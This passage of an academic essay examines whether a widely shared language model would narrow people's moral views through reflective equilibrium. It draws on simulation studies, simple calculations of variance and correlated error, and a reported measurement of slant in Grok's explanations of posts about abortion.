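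Freivogel then simulated many pairs of people who started with random commitments on the same topic. The share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7 percent at the start to 31 percent at the end. Complete agreement was less common. Among 2,444 pairs in which each person had a single possible end point, 648 (27 percent) reached the same one. In one example, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting points. About half led to a full equilibrium, and these ended at only 22 different sets of commitments.

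The simulated people came to agree more through reflection, without speaking to each other or to an AI, so if Ruth and Tom agreed more after using a model, that alone wouldn't show that the model had influenced them. Freivogel attributes the extra agreement to systematicity, an inductive bias everyone in the simulation shares toward a few principles that imply a lot. Reflection can make people's values more alike for the same reason that a chain of similar learners drifts, and a language model biased toward short, sweeping principles would strengthen the effect.

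Baumgaertner and Lassiter are less optimistic about agreement. In their model, a case is a list of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When a person's intuition about a case clashes with their principle, they can drop the intuition, change the central case, change the limit or come back to the case later. Each choice affects how later cases turn out.

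In simulated communities of ten people, members who started with different principles ended at nearly ten different equilibria. Many communities still split when everyone started with the same principle, and having more intuitions increased the splitting because it gave people more occasions to choose differently. The ten tended to agree only when they also considered the cases in the same order, ranked the features in the same way and had the same habits for resolving conflicts.

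Freivogel's simulations count compatible views as agreement, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's look for identical views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people also have no preference for simple principles and never reconsider a case once they have judged it.

A shared language model could supply much of what these ten people lacked by giving everyone a similar first principle, presenting the cases in the same order and handling clashes in the same way. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that influential members of a community would reduce the number of equilibria, and a model that everyone consults would be very influential. So if people who reflected alone ended with many principles, and people who used the same model ended with only a few, the model would be the more likely cause.

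### When agreement is objectionable

Philosophers have often complained that reflective equilibrium produces too little agreement. Some think that if there are moral truths, rational people who reflect well should converge on them. Even so, agreement among many users of a model supports a moral view only if something other than their use of the same model explains it.

Suppose Ruth and Tom both end at 6 with one model. If they would both have ended at 3 with another company's model, their agreement reflects the model they happened to use. If they would have ended at 6 with either model, they may have found reasons that persuade most people who think about lying. But the two models may also share a bias, as the common slant toward individualism suggests. Testing a third model with similar training wouldn't rule this out. Having people reflect without AI, or with a model deliberately trained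 to lean the other way, would be more informative.

Even if the end point depends on the tool, the tool may have helped. One model's text might mention that the employee on the layoff list may be about to sign for a house, while the other's leaves this out. Ruth and Tom would then reach a different view with the second model because they had overlooked that possibility. Someone could check for this by showing them the other model's principle and reasons afterward. We would have some reason to credit the arguments if they still preferred their own view after considering both, but not if they moved to whatever the latest model wrote.

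A defender of the loop can reply that every aid to reflection has a slant. Ruth might have discussed lying with a priest, taken a philosophy course or read a novel about a family secret, and each could have led her to a different view. If influence alone were objectionable, we would have to object to education too. This is a good answer to the complaint that a model influenced Ruth, but it works less well for a whole population, where the result also depends on how much the slants differ from one another.

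The arithmetic of the loop can show by how much. Suppose that people's tolerance for lies has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that whatever aid they use gets 40 percent of the weight. If people meet their aids at random, the standard deviation afterward is

√((0.6 × 2)² + (0.4 × standard deviation of the slants)²)

| Aid to reflection | Standard deviation of the slants | Standard deviation of people's views afterward |
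|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0 | 1.20 |
| Several models with similar defaults | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| Many teachers who differ as much as other people | 2 | 1.44 |
| Teachers whom people choose because they already agree | 2 | 2.00 |

The reply is partly right, because teachers also make people more alike in this example unless everyone picks a teacher who shares their view. But several similar models preserve hardly more variety than one does. Models and teachers also affect the average differently. If people start at an average of 6, the average falls to 4.4 when everyone uses a model with a default of 2, but stays at 6 when they learn from teachers whose own views average 6.

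A single source also makes mistakes harder to notice. When n people's errors have a correlation of r with each other, their average opinion is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of users of one model have a correlation of 0.1, a million users provide about as much information as 10 independent people. If the same million people were split evenly among a thousand teachers, and only pupils of the same teacher shared errors, they would provide as much as about 9,900. This calculation applies to moral views to the extent that people can get them wrong, for instance by overlooking how a lie affects someone.

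Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call the danger a "monoculture of advice". Whether this happens, they argue, depends on how few companies provide the models, how similar the answers are, how much the models adapt to each user and how often people act on the advice. They compare AI with print, which also shaped what people thought and therefore what was worth printing. Print took generations to do this and left a public record, while conversations with a chatbot are mostly private and can affect people all over the world within months.

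A company can also change a chatbot's slant for all its users at once, whereas someone seeking the same effect through a thousand teachers would have to persuade each of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues used 78 posts about abortion to test the feature on the social network X that has the chatbot Grok explain a post. Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often than posts in favor of abortion rights. The researchers traced most of this difference to one guideline in X's instructions, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". When they removed that guideline, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

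Some older sources, such as a sacred text or a national curriculum, have also reached millions of people, and critics have objected to them on similar grounds. Readers of the same book know they have read the same words, so they can at least compare their interpretations. But Ruth and Tom might each believe they had worked out their principle alone, and treat their agreement as confirmation.
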